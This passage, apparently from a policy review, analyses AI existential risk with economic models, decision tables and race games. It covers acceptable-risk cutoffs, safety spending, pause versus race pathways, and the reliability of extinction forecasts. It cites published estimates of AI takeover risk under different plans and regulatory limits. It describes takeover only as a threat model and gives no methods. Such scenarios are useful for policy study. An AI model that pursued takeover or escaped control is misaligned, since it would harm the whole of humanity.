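The cutoff depends on what would happen without AI. For 10% growth with AI and γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 12% if the economy would otherwise stagnate, and 4.9% if it would otherwise grow by 2%. Someone who compares a rich future with today's living standards, rather than with those that ordinary growth would bring, will accept far too much risk.

The choice between adopting now and never also leaves out the option of waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. His second model can show roughly how far the risk must fall to justify a delay. Suppose the risk is 3% and γ is 2. If AI brings only faster growth, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 0.14 percentage points. If AI also halves mortality, the risk has to fall by about 0.6 points, because waiting also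 postpones the health gains.

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that an AI able to double lifespans could also affect birth rates. If it doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 30% to 52%, and with still faster growth even near-certain extinction would be acceptable. To prevent this, harsimony applies risk aversion to the number of people as well, so that each additional billion matters less than the one before. One version of this gives an acceptable risk of 36%, and a more risk-averse version gives 8%. Economists have some evidence about how people value extra consumption, but it is hard to see what evidence would help them choose between these ways of valuing extra people.

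harsimony also warns that a cutoff designed for one decision becomes dangerous if society uses it repeatedly. A civilisation that accepted a 30% risk at each of five turning points would have a 17% chance of surviving all of them.

### What a statistical life is worth

A government that allows AI must still decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000, the group receives $10 million and, on average, one extra worker dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies routinely use about this figure, or more, to decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

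At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of income a year. This calculation counts only people alive now and only their own survival.

Jones compares the extinction risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity to avoid Covid, at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 per person. Eliminating a 0.3% risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, so the sacrifice was reasonable if it prevented at least a ninth of the deaths. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also limited because Covid mostly killed old people, while extinction would also kill the young, who have more years to lose. But people could see Covid deaths rise and fall as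 they changed their behaviour, whereas nobody can observe in this way whether spending on AI safety is working.

### How much to spend

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but the best amount to spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each dollar removes less than the one before. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

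On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The figure is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5%. Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0 and 2%. The optimal level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

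These percentages look much too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 a person. In his model, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 a person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation includes ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Including ten years of costs has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. His 15.8% is then the right answer for a 10% risk, and 8.3% is right for a 5% risk. For a 1% risk, the best amount to spend in his main case is zero.

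The table shows the best yearly spending, as a share of GDP, for different assumptions about effectiveness. The last two columns count ten years of costs.

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Jones's equation, 1% risk | Ten years of costs, 1% risk | Ten years of costs, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
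| 99% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Spending starts at zero in all three columns, because money that achieves almost nothing is better spent on something else. In the first and last columns, it eventually falls again because very effective research achieves its goal with little money. A government can't tell where it falls in this table, since Jones chose plausible values for effectiveness and nobody has measured them.

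A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. In his 2025 talk, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, about a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years that would cost each American about $2,900, which is worth paying if it lowers their risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. This seems achievable if safety research works at all, but under Jones's main assumptions the reduction would be only about 0.01 points. Under those assumptions, the spending would be justified only if the initial risk were above roughly 2.5%.

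Past spending is a poor guide to what a much larger safety budget would achieve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They consider this a great underestimate, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation. Even a careful study of what $100 million had achieved would be weak evidence about a budget a thousand times larger. The first money might pay for the most promising research, or it might be wasted until there are enough trained people to use it.

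### Could faster growth be safer?

In Jones's first model, society is safe as soon as it switches the AI off. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, think many dangers don't work this way. A world that stopped all research tomorrow would still have nuclear weapons, for example. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, extinction would eventually be certain.

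State risk is the danger that comes from the technology society already has. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% risk every year until it develops the means to make itself safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total is 4.9%. Faster growth might raise the risk in the next few years and still lower the total, because people spend less time in danger.

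Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growth can eventually make the future safer. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk first rises with wealth and then falls, as pollution has done in some countries. In their model, this happens only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is above 1. Otherwise, society never spends enough on safety to prevent eventual extinction. In their illustration, with γ at 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

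*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a different conclusion from the same mechanism. If richer societies should care more about safety relative to growth, then a society that is already rich has reason to put safety first now. The two conclusions are compatible, since a government can favour general economic growth while slowing the most dangerous research.

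Speed has a different effect on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, which comes from developing something new. If humanity performs ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is 9.6% whether the experiments take ten years or fifty. If rushing raises the risk of each to 2%, the total is 18%. In a passage from their newer version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise transition risk, but add that the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

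The risk from launching superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, so their main result gives little reason to hurry the launch. It does give a reason not to postpone the launch forever, since other technologies could destroy humanity in the meantime.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also applies only when all technology accelerates together. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Racing to build more capable AI while safety research continues at its present pace looks more like this example than like uniform acceleration.

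### Adopting slowly while learning

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give nearly the opposite advice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model a new technology that could raise productivity in many industries but might also be harmful, and society learns over time whether it is. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

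An invented example shows how this can happen. A technology would bring $100 billion of benefits this year. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case next year it would do irreversible damage equal to ten times its output that year. A year of small trials would reveal whether it is harmful. If the technology doesn't grow, waiting costs $100 billion and avoids an expected $100 billion of damage, so waiting and adopting now are equally good. If it grows by 50% a year, waiting still costs $100 billion but avoids an expected $150 billion of damage. The later benefits don't change the comparison, because society can still adopt the technology next year if the trials show that it is safe.

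The disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner comes mainly from different assumptions about whether stagnation is safe. In the example, society is safe while it waits and learns something useful. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, society remains in danger while it waits, and the solutions come from further technology. In the newest version of their paper (2025), they criticise the literature for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. Either assumption could be right for a particular danger. Slowing down helps with an untested AI system that developers can study in a laboratory, but not with an engineered virus that someone could already release.

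The case for slow adoption also depends on learning about the harms while waiting. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy article on work by the economist Joshua Gans, argues that if a pause can't teach anyone about the harms, there is no reason to pause unless one is "really worried". Small-scale use provides evidence about ordinary harms such as fraud. Extinction can't be studied from past cases, so evidence about it would have to come from tests and near misses.

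### One planner and one value of life

All of these models assume a single planner who chooses for everyone. Carl Shulman, quoted in a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier draft under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, says his main objection to that work is that it treats safety policy as a single global decision. Suppose ten countries each run an AI that gives them 10% growth, and each AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of extinction. A planner for all ten would compare 10% growth with 2 percentage points of added risk, find the ratio of 5 too low, and switch off all the AIs. Each country on its own would compare 10% growth with only the 0.2 points its own AI adds, get a ratio of 50, and keep its AI running, even if its leaders agree completely with the planner on the value of a life.

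A country that pays for safety research protects the whole world but may count only the benefits to its own citizens, and a company may count only the benefits to its customers and shareholders. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently if they don't bear all the damage it does to society. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

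The acceptable risk also differs from person to person. With γ = 2, an average American should reject an AI with a 2% yearly risk, but someone with half the average consumption should run it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Jones suggested in an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* that poorer countries may accept more risk, and that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the public. He also cautioned that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

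The risk is the crudest part of the models. In the first model, it stays at 1% a year for 40 years while the economy grows 55-fold. A real AI would change enormously in that time, and might become safer as people learned to control it or more dangerous as they came to depend on it. In the spending model, the planner knows how much each level of spending would reduce the risk, although researchers can't yet say how large the risk would be with no spending.

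The value of life is better measured, but only for small risks. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million for certain death. In his first paper, Jones uses a utility function instead of this simple extrapolation, but he fits it to a single number, six, which is how many years of consumption a year of life is worth today. If the number were four, which corresponds to a life worth about $6.4 million, the planner with log utility who refused to run an AI with a 2% yearly risk would run it for ten years, at a total risk of 18%.

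Extinction also destroys things that people don't consider when they choose a job or buy a safer car, such as the lives of later generations. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 1% chance that everyone dies, for example, as no worse than the certain death of 1% of people, though he acknowledges that many would think extinction worse. Anyone who agrees with them should accept less risk than his tables allow, and someone who sets no limit on the value of the future might accept almost none.

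## Comparing development pathways with decision tables

Bostrom's and Jones's models optimize a continuous quantity, such as years of waiting or a share of GDP. A government is more likely to choose from a short list of policies, and a decision table suits that kind of choice. The table has a row for each development pathway, a column for each possible state of the world, and a payoff in each cell for how well that pathway would go in that state.

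### Three pathways and three states

All the numbers in this table are invented. A payoff of 0 means human extinction, and 100 means the best future that superintelligence could bring. A payoff of 10 could therefore represent a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

| Pathway | Safety is easy (40%) | Safety is hard but time helps (40%) | Delay backfires (20%) | Expected value |
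|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 | 10 | 60 | 52 |
| Pause briefly before deployment | 85 | 50 | 45 | **63** |
| Delay for long by treaty | 60 | 70 | 20 | 56 |

The brief pause has the highest expected value (0.4 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 45 = 63), although it isn't the best pathway in any of the three states. If safety is easy, pausing is only slightly worse than racing. If safety is hard, pausing avoids much of the damage. Bostrom's model of launch dates often supports a brief pause too.

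This ranking holds even if analysts disagree considerably about the probability that safety is easy. If the chance that delay backfires stays at 20%, the brief pause is best whenever that probability is between about 24% and 64%. The treaty is best below that range, and racing is best above it. Analysts who distrust all such probabilities can use the same payoffs to compare the pathways by regret or robustness.

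Delaying superintelligence could make takeoff faster if the delay ends early or when it runs out. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan holds back software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make takeoff about five times as fast. A collapse of the deal in 2033 would therefore make takeoff 25 times as fast as without the delay, and a collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year might take a day.

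Forethought adds that this matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely, but a lot to someone who puts it at 10%. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a badly run pause can leave a country worse off than before, although even a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the government could learn the true state before choosing. It would race if safety is easy or delay would backfire, and sign the treaty if safety is hard but time helps. Its expected value would be 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, compared with 63 without that information. The difference of 13 is the expected value of perfect information, and no research programme can be worth more than that for this decision.

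Learning whether safety is hard in a way that more time would fix is worth the full 13 points, because the government would race in both of the other states and doesn't need to tell them apart. Learning only whether safety is easy is worth 5 points, and learning only whether delay would backfire is worth 3.

Real research gives unreliable answers. Suppose a study answers the key question correctly with the same probability in every state:

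| Chance that the study is right | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 8.6 |
| 100% | 13 |

The 60% study provides evidence, but it has no value for this choice because the government would pause briefly whatever the result. Information has value only if it could change the decision. A study that corrected the payoff of 85 to 80 would be worthless for the same reason, since the brief pause would still score highest, at 61. Before paying for research, a government should ask which result would make it choose differently.

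The value of research also depends on which pathways are open. If no treaty is possible, perfect information raises the expected value only from 63 to 68. Without new information, the possibility of a treaty adds no expected value, because the government would choose the brief pause anyway. Preparing for a treaty is therefore most valuable when a government is also researching whether it needs one.

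This supports a request that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies made in a 2026 open letter (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Someone who would not slow down today could still want those tools. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also favours preparing to restrain AI, while accepting that later evidence could count against the kinds of restraint actually available.

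Information is also worth less if it arrives after a choice that nobody can reverse. Forethought uses this point against Plan A, and leans towards first banning the growth of computing power and letting software advance slowly. If that proved wrong, countries could bring more chips into use later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

### Cost-effectiveness

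A decision table needs a payoff for extinction on the same scale as the payoffs for other outcomes. Barrett and Baum avoided this requirement by using cost-effectiveness analysis, which led them to suggest that safety research might do better than relinquishment, though they gave no figures for either.

Some invented figures show how the comparison works:

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Cost | Cost per percentage point removed |
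|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | – | – |
| Safety research | 8% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Relinquishment | 1% | $900 billion | $100 billion |

Safety research is ten times as cost-effective. But if the risk has to be below 5%, this research programme isn't enough, and a larger one might have diminishing returns. The choice then depends on how low the risk has to be, and that target is hard to set without some idea of how bad extinction would be. Cost-effectiveness analysis works best for dividing a fixed budget among options that each remove part of the risk.

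### One danger after another

Some pathways involve more than one dangerous step. In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether it would be better to develop brain emulations, which are working software copies of human brains, before other kinds of advanced AI. Emulated researchers might help make the later AI safer, but the emulations would bring their own dangers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation comes first, the transition to emulation carries a 10% risk and the later transition to AI a 12% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.88 = 79.2%, so the total risk is 20.8%. This is slightly worse than going straight to AI, even though emulation cuts the risk from AI by two-fifths. For the two paths to be equally risky, emulation would have to cut the risk from AI to about 11.1%.

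The same calculation applies to a treaty. If a long delay carries a 5% risk of some other catastrophe, it must reduce the risk at launch from 20% to below 15.8% to improve humanity's chance of survival.

### Comparisons with real pathways

Several works from 2025 and 2026 give numerical estimates for pathways like those in the table. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of effort. His estimates range from 7% under Plan A (which is separate from the plan in *AI 2040*) to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The 68-point difference doesn't measure the effect of any one decision, because a world where people were willing to carry out Plan A would differ from ours in other ways. Greenblatt also considers how likely each situation is, and suggests concentrating on Plans C and D, in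 which the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. It supposes that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible takeover. Under its preferred regulation, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would limit it. This would reduce the total risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The monthly limit would average about 1% for each of three companies. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

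The economist Li Gan finds a much larger reduction in risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan models a company that first puts its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can keep to the delayed schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version of this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including all the services from the first two years.

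These results are not independent, because Gan takes the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also uses the 40% to work out how productive safety research is. The model therefore shows what would follow if those figures were right. Its more useful result is that a company whose computing power is growing quickly can catch up on development later, so doing safety research first may set it back less than it seems.

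Other works compare pathways in words. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, and lists the research questions whose answers would show whether each is workable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, and argues that racing to build it would be riskier.

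### When rivals respond

So far a single government has chosen the pathway. Suppose instead that two equally strong countries each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gets the 63 from the first table, and if both race, each gets 52. If only one races, suppose it gets 70 and the other gets 40:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 63 | 40 |
| **Race** | 70 | 52 |

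Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 52. A planner who controlled both countries would have both pause, but neither country can reach that outcome alone. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up in such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

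The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n), so

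risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n.

Extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners. The formulas for all three levels of information give these risks when μ = 2:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60% | 0 | 20% |
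| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a leading team that sees a rival close behind will drop almost all its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 8, e = 1), the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

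Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also consider secrecy about capabilities, but note that it could make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors can't verify a treaty without learning something about what each side can do.

The model's pessimism depends partly on how it values a disaster. At full enmity, a team regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster that could kill everyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption. In their model of two states, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C, where C can be as large as one likes. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the model), their formulas give:

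| Cost of catastrophe, C | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses, whatever the other does |

If losing is less bad, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are unequal, so that the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both act alike, and C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up.

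So racing isn't always in a state's interest, even if it cares only about itself. But the model makes "pausing" unrealistically attractive, because it carries no risk and one state still builds a superintelligence if both pause, whereas a long ban would deny both the benefits. The result also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, but these are weak evidence that a government would give up a lead.

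An agreement also has to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This makes a short pause possible even without a treaty. But during a longer pause by both countries, computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats can catch up sooner. After two years, catching up takes 5.7 months instead of 12, so the other side has less time to respond and monitoring becomes more expensive.

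In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends this limit to 31.8 months. If both countries instead carry out verified safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. All three are well short of the five-year halt to frontier development in *AI 2040*. The exact figures depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible, though limits on the growth of computing power would weaken it.

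Gan also finds that if the follower keeps racing, limiting the leading country's monthly risk lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The limit slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up by building a very capable but less safe system. The 8% figure in Gan's other paper doesn't include this effect, because that paper models the rival only as a deadline.

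To prevent cheating, *AI 2040* relies on each country building its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that this threat would work. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return, so it might prefer to join the race. The threat is credible only if both governments still believe, perhaps many years and several elections later, that a fast takeoff would be worse than losing much of their economies.

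### Scoring on several objectives

A single payoff hides disagreements about what makes an outcome good. Analysts can instead score each pathway separately on survival, welfare, liberty and the distribution of power, and then give each objective a weight. The scores below are also invented, with 100 as the best:

| | Race | Brief pause | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Welfare | 90 | 70 | 30 |
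| Liberty | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Distribution of power | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total with equal weights | 50 | **60** | 50 |
| Total with survival 60%, welfare 20%, the others 10% each | 44 | 61 | **63** |
| Total with welfare 60%, survival 20%, the others 10% each | **68** | 65 | 43 |

Three people could agree on every score and still choose three different pathways. The scores still help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. They can also rule out any pathway that does worse than another on every objective, though none does here.

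An objective's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it. If the worst pathway had a 94% chance of survival and the best had 95%, survival should get a much smaller weight than if the range ran from 30% to 80%, however much people value survival. People often make the mistake of choosing weights by asking which objective matters most in general. An analyst should instead ask how much welfare people would give up to move from the worst survival score on the scale to the best.

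People can disagree about which objectives to include. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposal would give up useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though it expects the danger of such rule to be greater on the present course. Barrett and Baum point out that if a superintelligence could have experiences, its welfare might have to count too.

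Another problem with adding up scores is that a pathway certain to end in extinction could still get points for liberty, even though no one would be alive to have it. It makes more sense to multiply the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) takes roughly this approach to the date at which AI fully automates AI research. It estimates that, if there is no AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if this happens by 2035 than by 2027, and 55–90% more than if it happens by 2045. An early date makes it likelier that a few people seize control, and a late one gives authoritarian countries more influence. The table uses values from within those ranges, with invented chances of avoiding a takeover:

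| Date | Chance of avoiding takeover | Value of the future if avoided | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2035 | 70% | 1.4 | **0.98** |
| 2045 | 80% | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The latest date is the safest, but it does not score highest. Forethought calls its estimates rough, and they compare worlds in which the technology arrives at different times for different reasons, so a treaty that delayed it from 2027 to 2035 might not bring all the advantages of a world in which it was harder to build. The ranking also depends heavily on how bad authoritarian influence would be. Someone who considered the 2045 future as valuable as the 2035 one would score 2045 at 1.12 and prefer to wait.

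## Whether the probabilities are good enough to guide policy

In the decision table, the brief pause was best only if the probability that safety is easy lay between about 24% and 64%. A government that relied on the table to choose the pause would have to justify a probability in that range to the people its policy affected. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no government could justify forecasts of extinction from AI in this way. They object only to governments acting on such forecasts, not to academics or companies making them.

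### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor start from political legitimacy. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it owes an explanation to the people its restrictions hurt. Limiting the open release of AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies that use them. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

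Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps much in judging whether anyone can build a superintelligence, or would lose control of it.

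Theory helps estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the rate of impacts larger than any observed. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

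The remaining source of probabilities is people's judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons the forecasters gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasts might be too low, but they leave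 these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

### Can anyone check forecasts of rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against accepting a good forecasting record in place of an explanation, because no realistic record could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and calculate that each forecaster would have to forecast about a hundred million events under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

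The numbers are this large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck between the two sets of questions hide the small difference in skill. If both forecasters answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Of these, only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% matter.

Exaggeration is therefore detectable in fields with many rare events, such as insurance. The objection still holds for superintelligence, but for a different reason. People who are good at forecasting rare floods may not be good at forecasting superintelligence.

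### Who has to prove the case

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors examine many patients who turn out to be fine to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

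Narayanan and Kapoor want strong evidence before AI is restricted, much as a court does before it convicts someone. Price thinks a warning about AI should be taken seriously before it is confirmed, much as a doctor takes chest pain seriously. With superintelligence, restricting AI needlessly and ignoring a real danger could both do enormous harm, so whoever sets the burden of proof still has to judge how likely each mistake is.

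Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid that judgement by recommending policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), makes reducing uncertainty a goal of policy and resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of resilience measure. Some protect democratic institutions, some build the technical and political capacity for defence, some are useful however AI develops, and some make sense only if AI stays under human control. The essay argues that keeping powerful AI in a few hands, by contrast, would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

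Resilience is a sensible response to disasters that leave people able to recover. It would do much less against a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, so whether resilience is enough depends on how likely such a superintelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't try to quantify probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

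A reader of their 2024 essay raised a related objection to their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, the reader argued, it is hard to see how they can know which way a policy would move it. The reader accepted that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also help if it is high.

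### Deciding without a number

Price argues that when a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough probabilities. Suppose a government shares the values in Jones's model with γ = 2 and faster growth as the only benefit. If it allows the AI, it is acting as if the risk were below 4.9%, even if no one has written down a figure.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement was far more accurate than the official figure. But the engineers had designed and tested the shuttle's parts, which nobody has done for a superintelligence.

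This reply shows that a government can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't show that surveying researchers would improve that judgment. It also doesn't meet the demand for a justification the public could accept.

Rough estimates can be enough for some decisions. A commenter on Gary Marcus's Substack who works on the MTAIR project suggests first finding the probability at which a decision would change. The analyst then needs to know only whether the risk is above or below that cutoff. The table compares cutoffs from Bostrom's and Jones's models with the middle half of the AI experts' tournament forecasts (0.25% to 12%).

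| Model | Highest risk worth accepting | Position relative to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, all years count equally | 97% | Above the range |
| Bostrom, 3% discount rate | 44% | Above the range |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth and half the mortality | 29% | Above the range |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth only | 4.9% | Inside the range |
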